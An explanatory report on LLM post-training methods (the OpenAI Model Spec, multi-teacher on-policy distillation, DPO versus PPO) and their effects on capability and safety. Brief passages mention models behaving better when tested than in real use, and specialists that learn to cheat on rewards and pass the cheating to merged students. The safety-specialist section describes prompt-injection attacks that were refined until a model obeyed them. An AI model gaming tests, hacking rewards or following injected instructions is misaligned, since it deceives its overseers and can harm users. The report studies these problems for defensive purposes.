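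One of the new rules requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. This is relevant to the Apollo results because a model that reliably followed the rule would be less likely to behave better in tests than in real use.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show readers what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If OpenAI also teaches models from the text, as it does in deliberative alignment, easy examples will give the models little help with hard decisions.

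OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn the Spec's values and follow its principles, and will share results in future updates. Until it shares them, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether these methods work better than deliberative alignment or safe completions.

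Research OpenAI published in June may indicate one direction, although the company has not linked it to the new Spec. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside its training, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure from users.

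## Labs adopt multi-teacher on-policy distillation in 2026

In 2026, several labs changed how they fit many different skills into one model. They train a specialist model for each skill, then use multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to train a single model to match all the specialists.

### Why labs train specialists

Different skills need different kinds of reinforcement learning. A program can check a mathematical answer, but software engineering needs a sandbox where the model can edit and run code, and open-ended conversation needs a judge. The simplest way to teach one model all these skills is mixed reinforcement learning, which trains it on prompts from every domain at once. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "see-saw effect" in which signals from different domains interfere, so the model performs worse in each domain than a specialist could. If the model instead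 trains on the domains one after another, skills learned early can fade.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a second reason. As NVIDIA added training environments, each domain supplied a smaller share of every batch. This weakened the signal for each skill and made the domains harder to balance.

Interference can also affect one specific behavior. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on tasks such as customer service, some of which required it to ask the user for missing details. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to stop it.

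### How MOPD works

Ma and colleagues' version has three stages.

1. SFT. The base model learns from examples that cover all the target skills.
2. Specialists. The lab makes several copies of the SFT model and trains each with reinforcement learning on one domain, using whatever rewards and settings suit it.
3. Distillation. The student starts from the same SFT model and writes a response to a prompt from one of the domains. The specialist for that domain processes the response and gives its own probabilities for every token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

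The third stage minimises the reverse KL divergence between the student and the specialist, averaged over the positions in the student's response. If $p_t(v)$ is the student's probability that token $v$ comes next at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the specialist's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n}{n}\right], \qquad D_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

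Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the student's own responses. The sum in $D_t$ runs over every possible next token and weights each by the student's probability, so the loss is largest for tokens that have high probability under the student but low probability under the specialist.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1}$, or about 0.31. It would be 0 if the two models' probabilities matched.

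A lab can also estimate the loss from only the token the student wrote. That token's advantage is then the specialist's log-probability minus the student's, which is about +0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second. This version fits into existing PPO or GRPO software. Unlike GRPO, it can give different advantages to a good step and a later mistake in the same response.

The main alternative is off-policy SFT on the specialists' responses. Its known weakness is exposure bias. The student trains only on the specialists' text, so it never learns how to continue after its own mistakes.

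### Xiaomi's comparison

Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Xiaomi, tested MOPD on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and compared MOPD with five other ways of combining the skills. Two of these merge the specialists' weights directly, without further training. The domains leave different amounts of room for improvement, so the team put the scores on a common scale:

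$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{SFT model's score}}{\text{specialist's score} - \text{SFT model's score}}$$

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the SFT model solved 35.8% of the tasks, the specialist 51.2% and the MOPD model 50.4%. MOPD gained 14.6 of the 15.4 percentage points between the SFT model and the specialist, a normalised score of 0.95.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
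|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Weight merging, task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| SFT on specialists' responses | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| One domain after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Weight merging, simple average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

MOPD has the highest average and the most even results. The trade-off between domains was clearest when the team trained on one domain after another. Accuracy in mathematics, the second domain, fell while the model learned software engineering, the third.

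MOPD's average lead over mixed reinforcement learning is much less certain than it looks. Over 60% of the lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where MOPD solved 50.4% of tasks and mixed reinforcement learning solved 48.8%. The team ran each of the benchmark's 500 tasks once, so the difference is eight tasks and could easily be chance. In mathematics, the two methods' raw averages differ by less than 0.2 points.

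The choice of loss changed the average by half as much as that lead. MOPD averaged 0.909 when the team compared the specialist's 64 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student wrote. Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unknown whether either difference would hold with a different random seed.

They also don't report tuning the rival methods. They list one learning rate for mixed reinforcement learning and no settings for the SFT baseline. SFT's low score in software engineering could reflect a weakness of off-policy training or a poorly chosen learning rate.

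The last stage of MOPD also needed fewer samples than mixed reinforcement learning. It levelled off near the specialist's performance after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But training the specialists had already taken about as many samples per domain as mixed reinforcement learning, so a lab without trained specialists would save few samples overall.

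MOPD does not work with every strong teacher. In another experiment, the team replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's average in mathematics fell slightly below where it had started, and with the 64-token loss it fell to under 1%. At the start, the larger model's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the original specialist's were, measured by KL divergence. The original specialists were close to the student because they had started as copies of it.

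### What the labs that adopted MOPD reported

Xiaomi used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The merged model matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. It scored 2.2 points lower on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and 0.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that MOPD works on a large model. But Ma and colleagues do not compare it with any other method at that size, so the evidence that it works better than other methods still comes from the smaller experiment.

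DeepSeek then adopted MOPD for V4, and NVIDIA adopted it for Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA published how much of each specialist's advantage the student recovered. On SWE-bench Verified, the student improved from 65.8 to 71.7, close to the specialist's 72.5. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line tasks, the student reached 54.0, beating the specialist by 4 points.

NVIDIA's teams had developed many of the specialists in parallel, with different SFT data, and found that MOPD could not combine them well. Like Xiaomi's outside teacher, these specialists had become too different from the student. NVIDIA addressed this with a warm-up before MOPD, a small amount of SFT on data similar to the specialists'.

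| Benchmark | Before MOPD | MOPD without warm-up | MOPD with warm-up | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Without the warm-up, MOPD gained 6.4 points on GDPval and 2 on BrowseComp, compared with 17.8 and 13.4 with it. The table has no scores for the warm-up alone, so it doesn't show how much SFT could have gained without MOPD. NVIDIA says it lacked the time and resources to systematically test an alternative in which specialists first generate SFT data for the student.

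Neither step helped much on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. NVIDIA attributes this to the specialist having learned new ways of reasoning from extra training data. MOPD gives feedback only on what the student writes, so it helps little when the student rarely produces the right kind of reasoning.

Reflection also combined SFT with MOPD for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released in October. The lab trained one expert in agentic work and reasoning and another in helpfulness, safety and conversation. It first trained the student with SFT on both experts' training data and on responses the experts had written. Reflection says SFT alone did not recover the performance of both experts and that MOPD closed the gap. This is the most relevant evidence for MOPD in a very large model, but the table comparing the student with its teachers omits the SFT-only version,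 so readers can't see how big the gap was.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies MOPD mainly by exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use. Upstage, a Korean developer, merged twelve specialist models into one 250-billion-parameter model. It argues that this mismatch matters most for a model expected to work across every domain.

The labs disagree about how many possible tokens to compare at each position, which could affect the results. NVIDIA found that comparing many tokens did no better than using only the one the student wrote, and did worse on some agentic benchmarks. Upstage and Reflection compare the entire vocabulary. Upstage does this to remove sampling noise, and Reflection found that it took roughly the same time.

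### The benefit of working in parallel

MOPD also makes the work easier to organise. Ma and colleagues point out that each team can train for its own domain, with its own algorithm and rewards, without disturbing the others. If a run fails or needs new settings, only that specialist has to be retrained, whereas a failure in mixed reinforcement learning means restarting training for the whole model. For a lab with ten or more teams, this could justify a switch even if the final scores were no higher.

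But this only justifies training specialists, not merging them with MOPD. Ma and colleagues' own comparison of the methods lists weight merging and SFT on specialists' responses as equally suited to parallel work. Microsoft used the SFT method for MAI-Thinking-1 in June, the same month NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra.

NVIDIA's experience also suggests that teams using MOPD have less freedom than it first appears. When teams chose their own SFT data, MOPD could not merge their specialists well without an extra step.

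### Apple and Duke tune the SFT baseline

The strongest challenge to MOPD came in October from researchers at Apple and Duke University. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested whether MOPD would keep its advantage over a carefully tuned rival. They used four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and two sets of three specialists. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three agentic tasks: household chores in a text-based world, online shopping and database queries.

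The team tried up to five learning rates for each method, model and set of specialists, chose the best on separate validation data, and trained with three seeds. It collected responses from the specialists and kept only the successful ones for SFT. These are the results for the largest model, with the share of the specialists' total gains that each method recovered:

| Method | Recovery, mixed skills | Recovery, agentic skills | GPU-hours, mixed skills | GPU-hours, agentic skills |
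|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 98.2% | 99.0% | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| MOPD | 97.9% | 99.3% | 383.3 | 415.8 |
| Weight merging | 98.9% | 99.0% | Minutes of CPU time | Minutes of CPU time |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 102.3% | 100.3% | – | – |

SFT and MOPD were about equally accurate, but MOPD used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours on the first set and 23.1 times as many on the second. Nearly all of the extra GPU-hours went to generating the student's responses, which took around 90% of MOPD's training time. Scoring those responses with the specialists took under 3%, which fits Ma and colleagues' report that the specialists added almost no time.

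The ratios exclude the GPU time used to generate the specialists' responses for SFT, which was 13.6 GPU-hours for the first set and 45.3 for the second. If a lab ran SFT only once, including this time would reduce the ratios to about 10 and 7. If it trained many times on the same responses, the ratios would be closer to the original figures.

The results for the other three models were similar. Across the eight combinations of model and specialists, no distillation method was consistently better at recovering the specialists' skills. Mixed reinforcement learning recovered between 92% and 104% of the gains, and more than 100% in five of the eight cases, so there was little sign that improving one domain hurt another when training on three domains. Weight merging was less reliable, recovering 99% on average with the 8-billion-parameter model but only 87% with the smallest.

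Changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score by as much as 11.3 points. The best rates for SFT were about five times as high as those for MOPD, so using the same rate for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Discarding the specialists' failed responses raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 to 7 points, but it raised MOPD's by less than 2.

Xie and colleagues then re-ran four published studies in which on-policy distillation had beaten SFT: Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They tuned both methods and trained the SFT models only on successful responses.

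| Study | Tasks | Published lead over SFT, points | Lead after tuning, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | Mathematics, code, instruction following | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | School mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | Household tasks in a text-based world | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | Mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The lead shrank every time, most of all for TCOD. Xie and colleagues' first attempt at that study's SFT baseline, before any tuning, scored 65.7%, compared with the published 28.8%. They trained the model on every action in an episode, whereas the original software trains only on the last one by default.

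On-policy distillation still came out slightly ahead in all four studies. The re-runs were less careful than the main experiment, because for three of the studies the team chose settings using the same benchmarks it reported. Xiaomi's comparison was not among the four. Its SFT baseline might also improve with tuning, but nobody has shown this.

### Do the results apply to large models?

Xie and colleagues used far smaller models than the ones labs release, and merged three specialists rather than ten or twelve. They say their results don't establish whether SFT stays competitive at larger sizes. Reflection's experience with Beam suggests it may not, but it's hard to say how much weight to give this without knowing how well Reflection tuned its SFT. A large lab could settle the question for its own models by comparing its MOPD run with a tuned SFT baseline, which would cost much less.

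A harder test used 8-billion-parameter specialists to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student. SFT recovered 92.5% of the specialists' gains on the mixed skills and 99.3% on the agentic ones, while MOPD recovered only 77.4% and 73.3%. However, SFT damaged other skills much more. After training on the agentic tasks, the SFT student lost an average of 14.8 points on benchmarks outside its training, while the MOPD student lost 3.3.

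The better method therefore depends partly on what a lab wants to protect. The difference was much smaller when the specialists were the same size as the student, which is closer to what the large labs do. Across all models, scores on skills outside the training fell by an average of 3.6 points with SFT and 2.5 with MOPD.

A November study, *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), examined such losses more closely. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 students on narrow sets of mathematics problems. The students nearly matched their teachers on tests similar to the training data. On harder competition problems, however, students taught by several specialists through MOPD scored 11.2 points below their starting model.

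Some of this loss came from the specialists, which had themselves become worse at the harder problems. The researchers had sorted the benchmarks by whether the specialists kept their original scores, so the grouping itself guaranteed some forgetting by the specialists. But the student still lost 3 points on the harder problems when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student at most of the tests. Replacing a tenth of the training data with a broader dataset brought the student above its starting point on all five benchmarks, which suggests that narrow data was a large part of the problem.

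The study also tested whether a student can use two new skills together. MOPD improved one student at both coding and reading long documents, but the student's score on questions about long code files stayed at 44, while its two teachers scored 50 and 58. A lab that checks each skill separately would miss this.

Wang and colleagues compared MOPD with mixed reinforcement learning, not with SFT, and found that mixed reinforcement learning caused more forgetting (a loss of 15.7 points, compared with 11.2 for MOPD). Xie and colleagues found the opposite, with average losses of 1.1 points for mixed reinforcement learning and 2.5 for MOPD. The two studies used different training data, and Wang and colleagues did not tune the mixtures for either method or repeat their training runs. The evidence so far doesn't show which method better preserves skills outside the training data.

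### Safety specialists

Some labs now train specialists in safety as well. Upstage's twelve specialists include one for safety and one for abstention (declining to answer). Reflection sends all safety prompts to the expert it trained in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

NVIDIA trained a specialist to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or other data the model reads during a task. One model rewrote each hidden instruction until another model obeyed it, and NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked. A program then checked whether the specialist made the tool call the attacker wanted.

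NVIDIA could therefore measure resistance to these attacks directly, but its table of scores before and after MOPD leaves it out. The closest test in the table measures whether the model avoids making things up. The model's score on that test rose from 46.3 to 78.7, while the specialist scored 87.0.

Reflection's table comparing Beam with its two teachers covers capabilities and factual reliability. The report analyses the transfer of safety separately. Across several categories of harm, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These two figures alone don't show whether merging made the model more or less safe than its safety teacher.

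The controlled comparisons by Ma, Xie and Wang and their colleagues all tested skills such as mathematics, coding and tool use, and none of their main benchmarks measures refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. A lab that used this evidence to choose among MOPD, SFT and mixed reinforcement learning would be choosing on capability and cost.

Merging could affect safety because, in MOPD, the safety specialist usually supervises only the prompts the lab has labelled as safety prompts. If a harmful request appears in the middle of a programming task, the student may have learned how to respond from the coding specialist, which was trained differently.

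Reflection tested for a related problem it calls "split-braining", in which the merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. It put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes did not respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. If safe behaviour depends on similar cues, a model could refuse a request in chat but carry it out when acting as an agent.

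Specialists trained on rewards can also learn to cheat, and a student that matches them closely will copy the cheating. Upstage notes that its student has no reward to hack because it learns only from the teachers' probabilities, but that applies only to the last stage of training. When NVIDIA trained its software engineering specialist, it deleted later versions of the code from each task's history and blocked downloads from GitHub so that the model could not look up the solution. Anthropic found that a model which learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave elsewhere, so a lab needs to check each specialist for cheating before it merges them.

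## Controlled experiments on how the algorithm affects capability and safety

Comparing a lab's releases rarely isolates the effect of the optimiser. Researchers outside the leading labs have therefore held the data and the base model fixed and varied only the training method, mostly on small models. In their experiments, the optimiser's effect on capability depends on model size, the task and even the scoring rule, while its effect on safety depends heavily on the preference data.

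### Twenty versions of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods in about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the methods share one codebase, OXRL, so two runs on the same preference pairs differ only in the loss function. Li trained the models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The study took about 235 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $700 to rent.

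Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each method. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO, which adds an SFT term to the preference loss, scored highest at 53.9%, and SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%.

When a researcher tests this many variants, some will look better by luck. The usual test compares two methods and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. With a threshold of 0.05, one comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If 19 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

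$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowered the threshold to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, and kept the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The p-values for ORPO (0.013) and another variant, DPOP (0.019), were below the ordinary threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected one. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it performed worse.

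The variants may still be better than DPO, because a strict threshold and few seeds make real improvements easy to miss. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so a variant would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which is far too optimistic. In a later set of three DPO runs at the same size, the standard deviation was only 0.6. If that figure is more accurate, ORPO's four-point lead would have passed easily.

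Li also used each variant's published default settings without tuning them. The results give a lab little reason to replace DPO with one of its variants, but ORPO is worth testing again. SFT alone scored 54.4% at this size, so ORPO's SFT term may explain its lead.

### A fault in the seeds

After the main runs, Li discovered that many of the repeated runs were not independent. The seed was supposed to change the order of the training examples, but Li's code never passed it to the PyTorch component that shuffles them, which uses seed 0 by default. Three DPO runs with different seeds therefore produced the same model and each scored exactly 51.18%, which could be mistaken for evidence that DPO was perfectly stable.

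Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. DPO's new scores ranged from 48.2% to 49.6%, and SimPO's average was 38.7%, compared with 43.4% in the original run. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same, but the original DPO and SimPO scores were each higher than all three new ones, so a single run's score can be off by several points. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

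Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so the results at that size effectively come from one run per method. The fault may also have affected the comparison of DPO variants. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final training loss was identical on all five seeds, yet every variant's test scores differed between seeds. The paper doesn't explain how both can be true.

### How the ranking changes with scale

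These are the GSM8K scores for the main methods. IPO and KTO are variants of DPO. IPO uses a squared loss, and KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
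| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. SFT fell from second place to last. A lab that picked its method using small models and then scaled up would have chosen the wrong one, at least by this measure.

Li attributes the reversal to scale, but the training technique also changed. At 7 billion parameters, Li used LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. To check whether LoRA mattered, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models with full training and with LoRA. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. LoRA is therefore an unlikely cause, but ruling it out would take full training at 7 billion parameters, which Li's hardware could not handle.

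The scoring rule matters more, because the scores in the table count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% by that rule but 62.9% under a looser one that accepts answers in other formats. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO falls from first place to fourth under the looser rule, which gives DPO 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and SFT 80.3%. Li recognises that formatting contributes to the reversal. These figures suggest that formatting accounts for most of SimPO's rise, and that a lab interested only in correct answers would have preferred DPO.

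Differences between methods almost vanished outside the training task. Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on the harder competition problems in MATH. Their scores had spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but spanned only 0.54 on MATH, from 26.5% to 27.0%. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the MATH scores don't show which method is better. On three tests of general reasoning, the spread was 0.47 points.

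All the training problems came from GSM8K, so this result shows that the gains didn't extend far beyond problems like those in the training data. The choice of algorithm may still matter for a lab that trains on hard mathematics.

Running every method in the same codebase also doesn't guarantee a fair test. CISPO scored 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, far below the untrained model, although MiniMax had used it successfully at 456 billion. The run broke down numerically, so the score probably reflects the implementation or its settings. Li used one learning rate for every method, but the researchers at Apple and Duke found that the best rates for two methods can differ by a factor of five. Li's study also covers only one model family, uses synthetic preferences, and doesn't test coding, instruction following or safety.

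### The case for SimPO

Two months before Li's study, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* and recommended SimPO as the default for most teams with moderate compute. They attribute its success to three features. It averages log-probabilities over the length of a response, which counters the bias towards long answers. It requires the preferred response to win by a set margin. It has no reference model, so a poor one can't distort training.

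Their evidence comes mainly from chat benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B, they list length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores of 31.5% for SimPO, 28.4% for PPO and 25.1% for DPO. The three methods score within about a point of each other on GSM8K. Their table compiles results from separate studies, which may have used different data and put different amounts of effort into tuning, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

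The review and Li's study are compatible. SimPO may improve an 8-billion-parameter chat model and still lower a smaller model's score on school mathematics by 11 points. Li recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA, though this advice is based on a single run and the strict scoring rule. Ai2 tried SimPO while developing Tülu 3, and the resulting model scored below the SFT model. Because the results are mixed, a lab should treat SimPO as a candidate to test.

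The preference data can matter as much as the loss function. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of five public datasets, with identical training settings. Average scores over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, and instruction-following scores ranged from 69.9 to 80.4. In four of the datasets, a separate reward model's ranking matched the preference label for only 70–80% of pairs.

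### When the task changes after training

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how models perform on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with SFT and five preference methods. In one experiment, they trained the models on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles. An AI judge compared each summary with a human-written one.

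With Llama, DPO won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 58.1% on news, a gap of 31.8 points, compared with 3.8 points for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO and similar methods over-specialise because they train on a fixed set of responses, while GRPO trains on new ones from the current model.

But GRPO's win rate on news was 58.8%, almost the same as DPO's. Its gap was small because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit posts, at 62.6%. With OLMo, after SFT on news summaries, DPO's gap was almost twice GRPO's (30.6 points compared with 15.9), but DPO did better on news (60.4% compared with 52.1%). A lab choosing a method for a new task should look at the score on that task, because a mediocre method can look robust if judged by its gap alone.

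Better data for the new task helped much more than any change of algorithm. The researchers had a larger model write news summaries and treated these as the preferred responses. SFT on them raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4%, higher than DPO reached with or without the same data. However, the models trained this way often wrote summaries that followed one template, opening with "The article discusses" whatever the subject.

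### DPO and PPO on safety data

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report one of the largest published safety differences between two algorithms. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on general instructions and evaluated the results using scoring models released with the dataset.

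| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds on newly generated responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |

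PPO's large safety lead over DPO in the second and third rows mostly disappeared when the data changed, as the remaining rows show. Xu and colleagues suspect that DPO did badly at first because the preference pairs differed from the instruction data used for SFT. When they generated new responses with the model fine-tuned on safe responses, labelled them with a reward model and repeated DPO, the DPO model became as safe as the PPO model.

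However, it remained less helpful, and the study did not test whether unnecessary refusals were the reason. Ai2's later "Unpacking DPO and PPO" compared the two methods on five datasets and found a large safety difference on only one.

PPO also needed careful setup. On a set of introductory programming problems, PPO with a small batch cut a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. After the researchers enlarged the batch and made two other changes, PPO raised the score from 38.6% to 44.4%. Almost any other method would have looked better in a comparison with the first version of PPO.

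Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution about DPO. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the preference data contains only a comparison in which A is preferred to B. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as B's probability is 0, even if A has a probability of 0.1 and C has 0.9. PPO's KL penalty would rule this out, because the reference model never produces C. The example is extreme, since real models give every response some probability, but it shows how DPO can reach a low loss while making responses nobody rated more likely.

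### Why DPO can make a model refuse less

A shift in probability toward unrated responses can be dangerous if those responses are harmful. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that a fall in the probability of preferred responses, which they call "likelihood displacement", can undo safety training.

One experiment used DPO solely to make two models refuse harmful requests more often, though both already refused most of them. For each harmful prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than a response that complied. After training on these pairs, the models refused less often. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

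This happened because over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Razin and colleagues explain the problem with a simpler case, in which a model learns to answer "No" instead of "Never". A model scores each possible next token by how well the token's vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards a token with a very different meaning. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so a step from "Never" towards "No" may also be a step towards "Yes".

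These invented numbers show the effect of one such step:

| Token | Score before | Change | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | −2 | 2 | 86.7% | 48.8% |
| Never | 2 | −3 | −1 | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Yes | 0 | +2 | 2 | 1.6% | 48.8% |

The step made "No" about 20 times as likely as "Never", up from about 7 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "Yes" is now as likely as "No". In the real experiment with OLMo 1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

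For longer responses, the researchers derived a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal state vectors over the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The score is higher when the rejected response more closely resembles the preferred one. On two public preference datasets, training on groups of pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of preferred responses. When the researchers kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates as intended. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Meta had added such a term to DPO for Llama 3.

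This mechanism may also help explain the SafeRLHF results. Pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe are the most likely to cause displacement, and removing them made the DPO model safer. Xu and colleagues attributed the improvement to removing noisy and controversial labels, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe another cause. If $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is $\pi^+/\pi^-$ times as sensitive to $\pi^-$ as to $\pi^+$. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002, this ratio is 100. The ratio grows during training, so DPO does more to suppress rejected responses and less to promote preferred ones. In a small simulation, the problem was milder when the model was already likely to produce both responses.

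This favours on-policy data, yet the refusal pairs that damaged Llama and Gemma were on-policy. A fairly safe model usually produces two refusals, so its own responses make poor pairs unless someone filters them. Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO always has this effect, and they point out that many developers have used it successfully. A lab can easily check for the effect by tracking the probability of preferred responses during training and measuring refusals afterwards.

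### Truthfulness, bias and privacy

Safety covers more than refusals. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They applied SFT to each model, then PPO and DPO separately.

| Aspect | Average change after training | Stage most responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
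| Toxicity | Negligible | – |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% more | SFT |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse | SFT |
| Leaking private information | 12% more | PPO or DPO |

PPO and DPO had similar effects. For instance, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of immoral actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. A lab worried about bias or truthfulness would have gained little by switching between the two, because SFT on the same data caused most of the damage.

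The bias test measures whether the model agrees with a stereotyped statement. The researchers suspect that training made the models generally more inclined to agree with users, so the test may have detected sycophancy as well as prejudice. In the privacy test, a user told the model a secret and then asked for it, and a model trained to be helpful was more likely to reveal it. The models are old and small, and the training data did not target most of these qualities. Still, the results show that general preference data can make a model worse on qualities the labellers were not asked to judge.

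### Safety comparisons from 2025 and 2026

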